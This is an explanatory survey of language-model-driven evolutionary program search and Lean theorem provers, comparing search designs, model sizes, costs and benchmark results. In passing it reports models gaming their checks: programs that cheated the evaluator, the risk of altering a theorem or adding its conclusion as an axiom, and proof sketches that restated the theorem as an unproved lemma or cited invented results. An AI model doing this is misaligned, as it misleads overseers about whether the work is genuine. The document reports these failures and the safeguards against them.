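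No version was reliably better than the baseline overall. The most promising one edited a random earlier program 20% of the time and the best program otherwise. It beat the baseline on most of the 12 combinations of model and problem in 91% of simulated comparisons. This result would be significant on its own (p = 0.023), but not after correcting for the number of versions tested (p = 0.68). The full OpenEvolve-style versions came last, at 3%, although they helped gpt-oss-20b on the Heilbronn problem. Gupta and colleagues ran each version only five times per combination, so they could easily have missed modest improvements.

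Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, found much the same with a different kind of system, an agent that follows the scientific method. It states a hypothesis, predicts the result, writes code, tests it and compares the outcome with the prediction. The agent wrote a program for finding patterns in DNA that beat a standard tool. Smith then ran a test, announced in advance, that compared ten versions of the agent's loop with single, independent samples from the same model and prompt. Seven versions were no better than the samples. The full procedure was worse and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version's prompt contained only the problem, the required format and the previous attempt.

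Evolution did better in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models* (Pirazzini and Lange, 2026). Lange is also an author of ShinkaEvolve. The task was to write the fastest program for least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear relationship to data. Each approach was limited to 200 programs, generated in one ShinkaEvolve run, across two, five or ten shorter runs, or as independent samples.

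On the first of two tasks, the single run made the starting program 1.71 times as fast, compared with 1.48 times for independent sampling. On the second, its program was 1.15 times as fast as the one from independent sampling and 1.23 times as fast as the one from two shorter runs. Two shorter runs therefore did worse than 200 independent samples, which would be strange if the effect were real, so some of these differences are probably luck. The prompt mattered more than the search method. When Pirazzini and Lange gave the model a more basic starting program and less background, 200 independent samples produced no improvement on either task.

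### Ten records for $28

Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, used an equally simple loop on larger packings. In each round, Claude Fable 5.1 received the best program so far, its scores and the last 12 ideas tried, and wrote a complete replacement. The search ran for one night on a home computer, cost $27.72 and beat ten records for packing between 101 and 114 circles in a square. The improvements ranged from 2.4% to 5.4%, and Packomania, a website that has tracked such records since 1998, accepted them.

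The starting program, a conventional optimiser that tried many random starts, had beaten all ten records before the loop first called the model. The 14 rounds with the model then raised the combined score by about 1%, and almost all of that gain came from the first $5 spent.

The old records must have been weak. The best possible sum can't fall as the number of circles rises, because a tiny extra circle always fits into a gap, yet the records for 102, 103, 105 and 106 circles were all lower than the 5.164 for 101. On 26 and 32 circles, two more heavily studied sizes, Sander's search matched the records or came within a millionth of them, but didn't beat them.

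### Why removing evolution hurt in the original tests

One possible reason is that the original tests were unfair to independent sampling. Evolutionary search includes earlier programs in the prompt, so each new program uses more tokens. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured this in 600 runs of OpenEvolve and two other evolutionary systems on five tasks. With GPT-5 mini, each program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. Researchers usually compare the two methods at equal numbers of programs, which gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

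When Oved and colleagues matched the number of tokens instead, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was ahead by 23% to 28%. With programs that cheated the evaluator excluded, matching tokens reduced evolution's average advantage only from 9% to 7%. The AlphaEvolve team plotted its results against computing budget, so this objection may not apply to its tests.

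A lead of 5% can be large. Two of the three evolutionary systems beat independent sampling by 4% on the circle-packing problem, roughly the difference between a score of 2.53 and the record of 2.636. By comparison, AlphaEvolve had beaten the previous record by only 0.07%.

Search length probably matters more. In Oved and colleagues' data, doubling the number of independent samples eventually added nothing on the circles and 1.4% on the Heilbronn problem, while the evolutionary systems were still improving. FunSearch needed about two million programs to find its full admissible set, far more than $20 bought in Gideoni and colleagues' tests. A longer search gives evolution more time to build up improvements that independent sampling would have to find all at once.

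The problems differ too. Oved and colleagues suggest that evolution suits the Heilbronn problem because a good program can keep improving through many edits. Independent sampling also did worst on it in Gideoni and colleagues' table. The content of each sample may matter as well. FunSearch's samples were short functions that did no searching of their own, whereas Gideoni and colleagues let every program run for five minutes, long enough for a standard optimiser to do much of the searching. This can't be the full explanation, because AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication programs also did their own searching, and evolution still helped there.

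How much evolution outperforms simpler search on the same problem can depend on the model. On three tasks from computer systems research, evolution's average lead at equal tokens was about 2% with GPT-5 mini and 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On one of these tasks, planning low-cost data transfers between cloud servers, the lead was roughly zero with GPT-5 mini and between 53% and 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

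Many of these comparisons rest on very few runs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran each of their three evolutionary systems 40 times per task. On the data transfer task, the system with the worst average score had the best top score across its 40 runs. On the circles, OpenEvolve averaged 2.547 per run, and its best of 40 was 2.623. The 2.541 that Gideoni and colleagues got from OpenEvolve therefore looks like an ordinary run rather than a sign of what the system can do. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because testing all three methods cost more than $70 each time, so their counts of four and six out of nine could easily change with more runs. The original tests also used few runs, five per version for FunSearch and three for AlphaEvolve.

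A search's score halfway through predicts its final score well, so Gupta and colleagues dealt with this variation by starting 12 searches of different kinds and cutting them to five, then two, then one along the way. This used the same budget as five full runs of their simple baseline and raised the average score from 84.35% to 85.75%.

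## Changing the language model inside the search

Experiments that change the model and mostly keep the search the same have produced conflicting results. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, DeepMind's FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, while its AlphaEvolve system benefits from the best ones available.

Task size may explain the difference, because FunSearch's short functions and sparse prompts left less room for a larger model's knowledge to help than AlphaEvolve's longer programs and fuller prompts do. The choice of model still had some effect in FunSearch, which found a full admissible set with Codey but never with StarCoder.

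### A cheap and an expensive model in AlphaEvolve

Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. They ran AlphaEvolve on the first autocorrelation inequality, one of the nine problems in the $20 comparison, 50 times with the cheap model and 20 times with the expensive one.

The expensive model made better suggestions and often reached better scores in fewer steps, while the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. Still, running the cheapest model many times was the most economical way to beat the previous bound of 1.50992, and the model calls cost only a few dollars.

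The cheap model did worse on harder problems. It tended to need more than twice as many calls, and on Nikodym sets it never found the most elaborate constructions. Georgiev and colleagues don't say how many attempts it had, so it may have had a tiny chance of finding them.

They also found that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally called cheaper ones. Their explanation is that different models produce different approaches, so a weaker model adds variety even though its ideas are usually worse.

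### The cost of a success

Making twice as many calls at a thirtieth to a fifteenth of the price costs 7% to 13% as much, if the calls are about equally long. But the evaluator also has to run every program. AlphaEvolve gives each program a fixed amount of time, so doubling the calls doubles the cost of checking.

Suppose an expensive call costs 30 cents and succeeds once in 100 tries, while a cheap call costs 1.5 cents and succeeds once in 200. The average cost of a success also depends on v, the cost of checking one program. It is (c + v)/p, where c is the cost of a call and p is its probability of success.

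| Cost of one check | Expensive model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 | $3 |
| 10 cents | $40 | $23 |
| 27 cents | $57 | $57 |
| $1 | $130 | $203 |

The cheap model is the better choice only if a check costs less than 27 cents. It also loses its advantage if its success rate falls to one in 2,000 tries, because each success then costs $30 even with free checks, the same as with the expensive model. If its success rate is zero, spending more on tries won't help.

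*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) applies the same measure, the expected cost of a correct solution, to language models more generally. Lightweight models were the most economical on basic tasks, but complex problems required reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Evolutionary search makes cheap models more competitive because it keeps partial successes. Suppose a solution needs 15 improvements and the cheap model is half as likely as the expensive one to find each. If the search keeps each improvement, the cheap model needs twice as many calls. If all 15 have to appear in one run without selection, it needs 2^15, or 32,768, times as many. With five improvements the factor is 32, which would cancel out a thirtyfold price difference.

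### Six models on a problem about noisy messages

Zhai and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's size and how quickly it helped X-evolve reach a known record. Their test problem uses 13 symbols arranged in a circle, where noise can turn each symbol into one of its neighbours. The task is to choose as many five-symbol words as possible so that no two can be confused. The largest known selection contains 9,633 of the 371,293 possible words. Each model had three runs of up to 10,000 calls.

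| Model | Parameters | Calls needed to match the record |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 1,287, 2,141 and 1,037 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 736, 1,211 and 4,199 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 32 billion | 1,132, 503 and 2,507 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 2,077, 456 and 3,680 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 8 billion | never matched it |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7 billion | 147, 1,061 and 1,181 |

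The smallest model was the fastest on average, but three runs are too few to rank the successful models. Their averages differ by a factor of at most 2.6, while runs with the same model differ by a factor of up to eight.

Only one model failed, reaching 9,126 words. It often did not follow instructions, including the one to mark the adjustable parts of its program, a step X-evolve depends on.

The setup also removed much of the task that might have revealed differences between the models. The prompt specified which positions in a word to compare, so the models only had to write a function that ranked the words. The test measured only how long each model took to match a known result, so it can't show whether a larger model would have gone further.

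### Small models with the same amount of computing

Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, tested whether larger models justify the extra computing they use. They ran four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B on three AlphaEvolve problems. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a 14-billion-parameter model uses 3.5 times as much computing as a 4-billion-parameter one on the same text.

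The larger models did better when every model got the same number of calls, but most of their lead disappeared when every model got the same amount of computing. With equal computing, the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored almost the same on the problem of the distance ratio between 16 points. On the 26-circle problem, the two larger models scored almost the same until they came close to the record.

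This held only for models that could make progress on the problem. On the Heilbronn problem, Llama 3.1 8B scored zero with both OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve, because none of its runs produced a valid arrangement in 512 calls. It could produce valid arrangements with a simpler search that always edits the best program so far, and averaged 25% of the best published score. It reached 44% when Xing and colleagues split the 512 calls among ten parallel runs and gave more calls to the promising runs. Qwen3-8B, which is the same size, reached 87% with that method.

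*EvoFlux* (2026) reports a similar threshold on a different task, planning sequences of software tool calls. With an enlarged search budget, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 3.94, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 3.85. Two models with around 3 billion parameters also improved with the larger budget, but reached only 2.45 and 2.15.

### Good answers and good edits

A model that answers well on its own isn't always good at improving earlier answers. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 models on eight tasks, including planning routes through 30 and 60 cities, packing bins, finding equations and writing prompts. Every model started from the same solutions and had two runs of 300 calls per task. They also recorded the best of 12 answers from each model without search.

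Models that gave better unaided answers usually got better results from the search, but some models with similar unaided answers got very different results. On the 60-city route, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B gave similarly good unaided answers. During the search, Gemini kept making small improvements to good routes, while Mistral kept proposing very different routes that were rarely better.

The best predictor of a language model's final score was how often its new solutions improved on the ones in the prompt. A statistical model based on unaided performance and the size of the edits explained 20% of the variation in final scores, and adding this improvement rate raised that to 37%. The relationship holds partly by construction, since a run with more improvements tends to end with a higher score.

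A second experiment gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues paired models that gave similarly good unaided answers but differed in how often they improved earlier solutions. They had the weaker improver write a growing share of the new solutions. On the 60-city route and a bin-packing task, the final result got steadily worse as this share rose. The effect on prompt writing was smaller and less consistent.

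The most capable models weren't always the best value. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model improved a lot at moderate cost, while some models that gave better answers on their own improved less per dollar.

### Combining cheap and strong models

Tanveer (2026) argues in *LEVI* that better search design can replace larger models. His search system, also called LEVI, gives about 90% of the edits to small or inexpensive models. The rest go to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, which receives good programs of several different kinds and has to propose one of a new kind. LEVI beat the best published results on six of seven tasks from computer systems research. It cost $4.50 on most tasks, compared with $15 to $30 for the earlier systems, which used GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

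That comparison changes both the search and the models, so Tanveer also compared LEVI with other systems, giving each system the same small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 750 evaluations. On a task about scheduling database transactions, LEVI scored 67.6 and OpenEvolve scored 59.9, so the design of the search matters.

To see what the stronger model contributed, Tanveer compared the system with and without it, running each version three times with a budget of $0.50 per run. On transaction scheduling, the small model did slightly better alone, scoring 67.4 compared with 64.7. On a task about running jobs on cheap cloud servers that can be withdrawn at any time, the two versions scored about the same.

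The stronger model made a clear difference on the third task, balancing the load on the processors that run a large model. All three runs with the small model alone stopped at 57.2, with structurally identical programs. The mixture averaged 63.9 because it found kinds of program that the small model never found. This is better evidence of a real limit in the small model than the Nikodym failure, because both versions had the same budget. However, three short runs can't show that the small model had no chance of finding those programs.

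A few expensive calls can be enough to get past such a step. Suppose a solution needs 15 improvements, and calls cost 30 cents for the strong model and 1.5 cents for the cheap one, as before. On each call, the strong model has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the next improvement. The cheap model has a 1 in 200 chance for 14 of them and no chance for the last, so it can't finish alone. If checking is free, the strong model alone needs 1,500 calls on average, which cost $450. If it makes only 10% of the calls and the cheap model makes the rest, the search takes about 3,545 calls on average but costs only about $154.

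*Relay, Don't Route* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the order in which to use the two models. The strong model, Qwen3.5-Plus, cost four times as much per input token and six times as much per output token as Qwen3.5-Flash. Every method used ShinkaEvolve's search, with a budget equal to the cost of 100 rounds with the strong model and a limit of 200 rounds. The table shows averages over three runs, and higher is better.

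| Task | Cheap only | Strong only | Random mixture | Cheap, then strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles in a square | 2.321 | 2.445 | 2.456 | 2.536 |
| Circles in a rectangle | 2.265 | 2.347 | 2.357 | 2.362 |
| Transaction scheduling | 3,874 | 3,722 | 3,818 | 3,943 |
| Placing models on processors | 26.244 | 26.104 | 26.202 | 26.248 |

The cheap model alone did better than the strong one on the last two tasks, even though it reached the 200-round limit after spending less than half the money.

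In the last column, the cheap model explores several separate paths until it stops making useful progress. The strong model then continues from a small set of good and varied programs. This order makes sense because most of the progress comes early, and the cheap model can make much of it. In 60 trial runs of 100 rounds, more than three quarters of the total improvement came in the first 20 rounds. Over those 20 rounds, the cheap model's improvement was 82% to 101% of the strong model's, depending on the task.

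Starting with the cheap model wasn't enough by itself. When Luo and colleagues switched to the strong model at a fixed point, the average on the square was 2.393, lower than with the strong model alone. However, this version's results varied so much that three runs provide little evidence about the difference.

Zhang and colleagues found that weaker models make a search worse. That finding seems to contradict these results, but the two studies held different things constant. Zhang and colleagues replaced each good call with a worse one, while Luo and colleagues kept the budget constant, so they could make several cheaper calls for each strong call they gave up. X-evolve is closer to Zhang and colleagues' case, since choosing at random between two models for each call brought no improvement there.

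### Which result to compare

The ranking of models can also depend on how researchers test the finished program. In *Large Language Model–Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used three models to evolve a route planner that repeatedly removes part of a route and rebuilds it. The table shows how much longer the planner's routes were than the best known ones on large test problems.

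| Limit on the finished program | Original program | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Grok-4.1-Fast | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 iterations | 4.18% | 2.09% | 2.26% | 1.84% |
| 10,000 iterations | 3.25% | 1.21% | 1.29% | 1.03% |
| 60 seconds | 10.38% | 4.71% | 2.72% | 2.68% |

DeepSeek's planner was slightly better than Grok's for a given number of iterations but much worse after 60 seconds, probably because each of its iterations takes longer. Yu and colleagues seem to have evolved only one planner per model, so some of these differences may be luck.

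One model can have the higher average while another produces the best single result. Averages and best results also diverged when Beck and colleagues trained a model during the search. On the circles-in-a-square problem, Luo and colleagues' cheap model had the lower average, but its best run reached 2.506, compared with 2.477 for the strong model. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that their smallest model, Qwen3-4B, produced useful solutions only occasionally.

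If only the quality of the final result matters, the stronger model is usually the better choice. *RefineEvo* (2026) compares models on finding short routes. After evolution, GPT-4o-mini's program produced routes 16.57% longer than the best known ones, slightly better than the 17.75% that the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 reached without evolution. But evolution helped Claude more than any other model, and its final program's routes were only 5.45% longer than the best known ones.

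These differences reconcile most of the conflicting findings. Model size made little difference in X-evolve because the prompt and the ordinary search supplied much of the solution, and every model that could follow the instructions could reach the target. Model size mattered more for Nikodym sets and load balancing, where progress required a kind of construction or program that the cheaper model didn't find. Between these extremes, a weaker model mainly needs more attempts, and whether it is the better choice depends on the price of a call and the cost of checking its programs.

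## Theorem provers that sample until a proof checker accepts

The evaluator for theorem proving is usually a proof checker, which only accepts or rejects a proof. This gives a search less guidance than a numerical score, such as the sum of the radii in a circle packing, but acceptance is far more reliable than a passed software test or a judge model's approval. A proof checker also makes it possible to work on questions where there is no object to score, such as whether a statement holds for every whole number.

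### What Lean checks

In Lean, the proof checker behind all the systems below, a theorem and its proof are both code. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, show their prover this example:

```
theorem add_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := by
  simp
```

The first line states that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. The second line calls `simp`, one of Lean's tactics, which are commands that work towards proving the current goal. `simp` simplifies the goal using known facts and produces a complete derivation. Lean's kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules. The check is the same regardless of how the tactic found the derivation or whether a person or a model wrote the code.

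A prover can also write `sorry` in place of a missing part of a proof. Lean then checks the rest, so the prover can test an outline before filling in the details. A finished proof can't contain `sorry`. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) checks finished proofs with an open-source tool called SafeVerify. The tool runs the submitted proof through a fresh copy of the kernel and confirms that the proof establishes the original statement and assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Without these checks, a model could change the theorem or add the conclusion as an axiom. A mistranslated theorem or a bug in the checking software can still produce a false success.

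Apart from such cases, a failed attempt uses only computing time. Lean rejects bad proofs no matter how rare good ones are, so nobody has to read the bad ones. An expert would have to check proofs written in ordinary language, so a thousand bad ones would be a serious burden.

### Whole proofs, single steps and repairs

Provers use Lean's feedback in different ways. In whole-proof sampling, the model writes many complete candidate proofs and Lean checks each one. This is the same repeated sampling used in the coding benchmarks. In tree search, the model proposes one tactic at a time, Lean reports which goals remain, and the system decides which partial proof to extend. A repair agent writes a draft, reads Lean's error messages and edits the draft until it passes.

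A tree search can abandon a bad idea after one step, but it may have to try a very large number of steps. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares published results on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, most of them from high-school competitions. BFS-Prover, a tree search with a 7-billion-parameter model, solved 70.8% with a budget of about 2.5 million steps per problem. The DeepSeek prover of the same size solved 75.6% with 32 attempts at a whole proof per problem, or about 144,000 tokens at their average length.

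The two models had different training, so this doesn't show that generating whole proofs is the better method. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), a position paper, reported that no systematic comparison was known. It also warned that a search can't succeed if the model doesn't produce good steps.

### The open provers of 2025

DeepSeek released its prover in April 2025. A few months later, *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced two much smaller ones. The table shows the share of miniF2F problems each prover solved.

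| Prover | Parameters | 32 samples | 1,024 samples | 8,192 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | 84.6% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 with repairs | 32 billion | 90.4% | 92.6% | not tested |

With repairs, the larger Goedel prover solved more problems in 32 samples than DeepSeek's did in 8,192. The gap was wider on PutnamBench, a set of about 650 harder problems from an undergraduate competition. DeepSeek's prover solved 22 problems with 32 samples and 49 with 1,024 (47 by Lin and colleagues' count), while Goedel-Prover-V2 with repairs solved 57 with 32 samples and 86 with 184. In February 2025, the first *Goedel-Prover* (2025) with 32 samples had already beaten an earlier DeepSeek prover with 3,200 by 2.7 percentage points.

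Extra samples helped little by comparison. Increasing the number of samples 256-fold, from 32 to 8,192, let DeepSeek's prover solve about 16 more miniF2F problems and the larger Goedel prover about 10 more.

Lin and colleagues also used the older model's successes to train the newer one, running DeepSeek's provers on a large scale to collect proofs for the first stage of training. They then repeatedly trained their own models on correct proofs those models had found. A proof that one model rarely finds can thus become easy for the next model to find. When a problem stayed unsolved, they generated simpler versions of it, including goals left over from failed proofs. Late in training, success on the first try kept rising while success within 32 tries fell, a pattern also seen in reinforcement learning on other tasks. They countered this by averaging the trained model's weights with those of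 an earlier version.

Repairing failed proofs took less computation than drawing more samples to reach a similar solve rate. In the standard setting, the model could revise each failed proof twice, and the token limit rose by only a third, from 30,000 to 40,000. Thirty-two samples with repairs solved 90.4%, compared with 90.5% for 128 samples without them. With a longer token limit and up to five revisions, 32 samples solved 92.7%, slightly more than 8,192 samples without repairs. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers withheld Lean's error messages, so extra attempts alone don't explain the benefit.

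### AlphaProof

The best-known tree search prover is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it reached the silver-medal standard.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* explains that AlphaProof's neural network first learned to predict the next tactic by training on human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. People have written far too few formal problems to train such a system, so DeepMind automatically translated many problems written in ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then practised on these by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking its proofs.

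AlphaProof's search resembles that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program. Each position in the search tree is a set of goals still to be proved, and each move is a tactic. Unlike a move in a game, a tactic can split one goal into several, all of which need a proof. AlphaProof therefore works first on the goal that looks hardest, since that goal will probably determine how long the whole proof takes.

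For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training during the attempt. It generates many variants of the target problem, tries to prove them, and learns from the ones it solves. Unlike repeated sampling, this can raise the chance of finding a proof on each try. If the chance rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the search needs about a thousand more tries instead of a million. Kimina-Prover, an open prover, solved 87.7% of miniF2F with 1,024 samples and 92.2% after training of this kind, though Lin and colleagues list the computing budget for the second result as unknown.

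Sampling until a proof checker accepts takes time. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that its systems solved one Olympiad problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others, while human contestants have nine hours for all six.

### Competition mathematics in 2026

Provers now solve most problems in the competition benchmarks. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) solved 242 of the 244 miniF2F problems with one attempt each, and the other two with more samples and a proof in ordinary language as a guide. On PutnamBench, it solved 75.6% of problems with one attempt each. An earlier system, Hilbert, solved 70.0% with up to 1,840 attempts per problem.

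h1, the prover that Moalla and colleagues describe, has since solved 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems using GPT-5.5, with one attempt each and an average cost of $9.17. The researchers made eight more attempts at each of the last two, one of which had a corrected statement by then. Seven attempts succeeded on one problem and one on the other. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 also solved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad, at about $8 per problem. In the faster of two runs, the six took 160 minutes in total.

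"One attempt" can now involve far more than one sample. Goedel-Architect can revise its proof plan 16 times in a single attempt. The longest successful attempt by h1 took 95 hours, and in one successful attempt h1 summarised its progress and started again 1,123 times.

### AlphaProof Nexus

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) moved from competition problems to open ones in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, combines AlphaProof, the general language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, and an evolutionary search based on AlphaEvolve.

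The search evolves proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but may still contain `sorry` in place of missing proofs. Ten copies of the model work in parallel. In each session, a copy receives one earlier sketch to improve and feedback from two others. It can make up to 90 edits, with Lean checking the file after each, and can call AlphaProof up to five times to prove the missing parts. AlphaProof may return a proof, a disproof or neither. A disproof shows that the plan relies on something false. The system stores these results so no other copy has to repeat the work.

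Lean can't rank unfinished proofs by how close they are to success, so the researchers devised a way to score them. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks seven of these proof sketches at a time by how plausible, clear and original they are. The system turns the rankings into Elo ratings, as in chess, and gives priority to sketches that have high ratings or that it has rarely tried. An inaccurate rating can waste time, but it can't make a wrong proof pass, because Lean still checks the final result.

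Tsoukalas and colleagues illustrate the process with Erdős problem 125, open since 1996. The problem concerns the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, for every large enough N. The model proposes that the answer is no and writes a proof sketch with four missing parts. AlphaProof proves three of them but fails on the main one. The model treats this part as too big and breaks it up, using the fact that some powers of 3 and 4 are very close to each other. AlphaProof then proves all the remaining parts.

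The team ran the system on all 353 Erdős problems and variants that volunteers had translated into Lean by early February 2026, and it solved nine. Two of the nine are parts of a question from 1970 on which several mathematicians had published partial results. After the team shared its solutions, someone noticed that a small change to a construction in the original paper would also have answered both parts.

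The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini had selected the 492 as interesting but not famous, and a Gemini-based agent had translated them into Lean. People then reviewed the 44 and found them correctly translated and previously unproved.

Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in model calls, plus about $60 for AlphaProof. These figures exclude the money spent on the other 344 problems. The Nexus team told Adamczewski that solved OEIS conjectures cost roughly $10 each on average, and up to about $50.

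The failures often had flaws that a human reader might have missed. Many of the top-rated unfinished sketches put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that merely restated the theorem, despite instructions in the prompt not to. Others relied on "known results" that the model had invented. None of these sketches could pass as a proof because each still contained a `sorry`.

### How much of the machinery was needed?

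Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave the nine solved Erdős problems to simpler versions of the system. In the basic version, each copy of the model works alone, editing one file and reading Lean's errors, with no ratings, shared sketches or AlphaProof. They made 100 such attempts per problem and divided them into ten groups of ten, to match the ten copies in a full run. All four versions succeeded at least 90% of the time on five of the nine problems. The table shows the results for the other four problems.

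| Erdős problem | Basic | With AlphaProof | With evolution | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 138 (variant) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |

The basic version solved all nine problems at least once, which surprised the researchers. They had chosen the full system because simpler agents did poorly on competition benchmarks during planning, but language models had since improved. The full system cost two to five times less than the basic version on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on most of the others. Evolution without AlphaProof was no better than the basic version on any of the nine.

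The comparison favours the full system in one respect, because it covers only problems that system had already solved. The basic version might have solved some of the other 344, but nobody ran it on them.

The language model mattered more than the search around it. With Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the basic version solved none of the nine problems in 100 attempts per problem and a 24-hour limit. AlphaProof alone also solved none, with about 64 hours of specialised chip time per problem. After 100 failures on a problem, the true success rate could still be up to about 3%, but the results show that using the smaller models did not save money here.

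In the post *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, Adamczewski reports testing simple agents on the full set of 492 OEIS conjectures. Each model had a command line, a text editor, Lean and a $50 limit, and made one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus. A more elaborate agent and access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference on a random subset of 100. The total settled across all the experiments was 160.

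Some of this lead must come from newer models, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two and three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adamczewski also didn't recheck the translations, so some of the 147 may be easier than the conjectures they came from.

The attempts in which Claude Opus 4.8 settled a conjecture cost $10 on average. If each of the other 345 attempts used its full $50 limit, the total was about $18,700, or $127 per settled conjecture. On the subset of 100, the best model, Claude Fable 5, settled 44 with a higher limit of $200. The share settled rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending.

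### h1

Moalla and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same model as AlphaProof Nexus. In h1, the model edits a Lean file, receives errors and remaining goals after each edit, and can search Mathlib until it submits the file or runs out of turns. If the validator rejects the proof, a second call to a language model summarises what worked and what failed, and the proof-writing model continues from there until it succeeds or reaches the spending limit. The model gets no instructions on how to divide up the proof.

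On five of the Erdős problems, h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 82.5% of attempts, at an average cost of $121 per success. The full Nexus system succeeded 76% of the time, at $317. These costs cover only successful searches, because the Nexus team didn't publish the costs of failed ones. With failures included, h1's average was $138. On a sixth problem, number 125, all 16 h1 attempts ended in Lean timeouts, while the full Nexus system succeeded half the time.

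h1 also matched *Goedel-Architect* when both used DeepSeek V4 Flash. One h1 attempt per problem solved 598 PutnamBench problems at an estimated $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect solved 597 at $1.47 each, with four attempts and proofs in ordinary language to start from.

A simple loop can still waste most of a model's ability. AxProverBase, another simple prover, makes the model rewrite the entire proof after each round of feedback. With Gemini 3 Flash and a $20 limit, it solved 18 of 100 PutnamBench problems, while h1 solved 69. Over 40% of AxProverBase's failed compilations stopped at an invalid library import, an error that h1 prevents by loading Mathlib in advance.

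The prompt also affected results, especially on open problems. h1's detailed prompt describes the tools and tells the model not to give up just because a problem is famous or unsolved. On six Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts, with every attempt limited to $150.

Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol on 236 statements listed as open, and h1 settled eight of them, two after the researchers corrected the statements. One result shows that nine quantum systems with ten levels each can be entangled so that any four of them, examined without the other five, look completely random.

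### What a one-attempt test would have shown

Solving nine of the 353 Erdős problems (2.5%) took ten copies of the model working together on each problem. The same model would have looked weaker in a test that gave the basic version one attempt per problem.

Moalla and colleagues compared three systems on six Erdős problems and give each system's average success rate. Multiplying that rate by six gives the average number of problems the system would solve per test. All three systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their attempts differed in cost and length.

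| Attempts per problem | Nexus, basic | h1 | Nexus, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 4.8 | not reported |
| 10 | 4.9 | 5.0 | not reported |

With one attempt at each problem, the basic version would solve about two of these six. Even if it always solved the other three of the nine, it would solve only about five in total, or 1.5% of the 353. With ten attempts at each, it would solve about eight of the nine. The model is the same in both cases, and Lean rejects any false proofs among the extra attempts.

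Problem 125 shows the effect most clearly. Only one of the basic version's ten groups of ten attempts succeeded, so its single-attempt success rate was probably about 1%. A single attempt would almost certainly have failed, even though the model could solve the problem with only Lean's feedback and about a hundred attempts.

The full system's score also depended on luck. When the researchers reran it ten times on each of the nine problems, it succeeded in 80% of the runs, so a second sweep would solve about seven of the nine on average. It solved problem 152 in only one run out of ten. If its true chance on that problem was 10% and the sweep tried each problem once, the sweep would have missed, on average, nine equally difficult problems for each one it solved. The 344 failures may therefore include several problems that the system could solve with more attempts.

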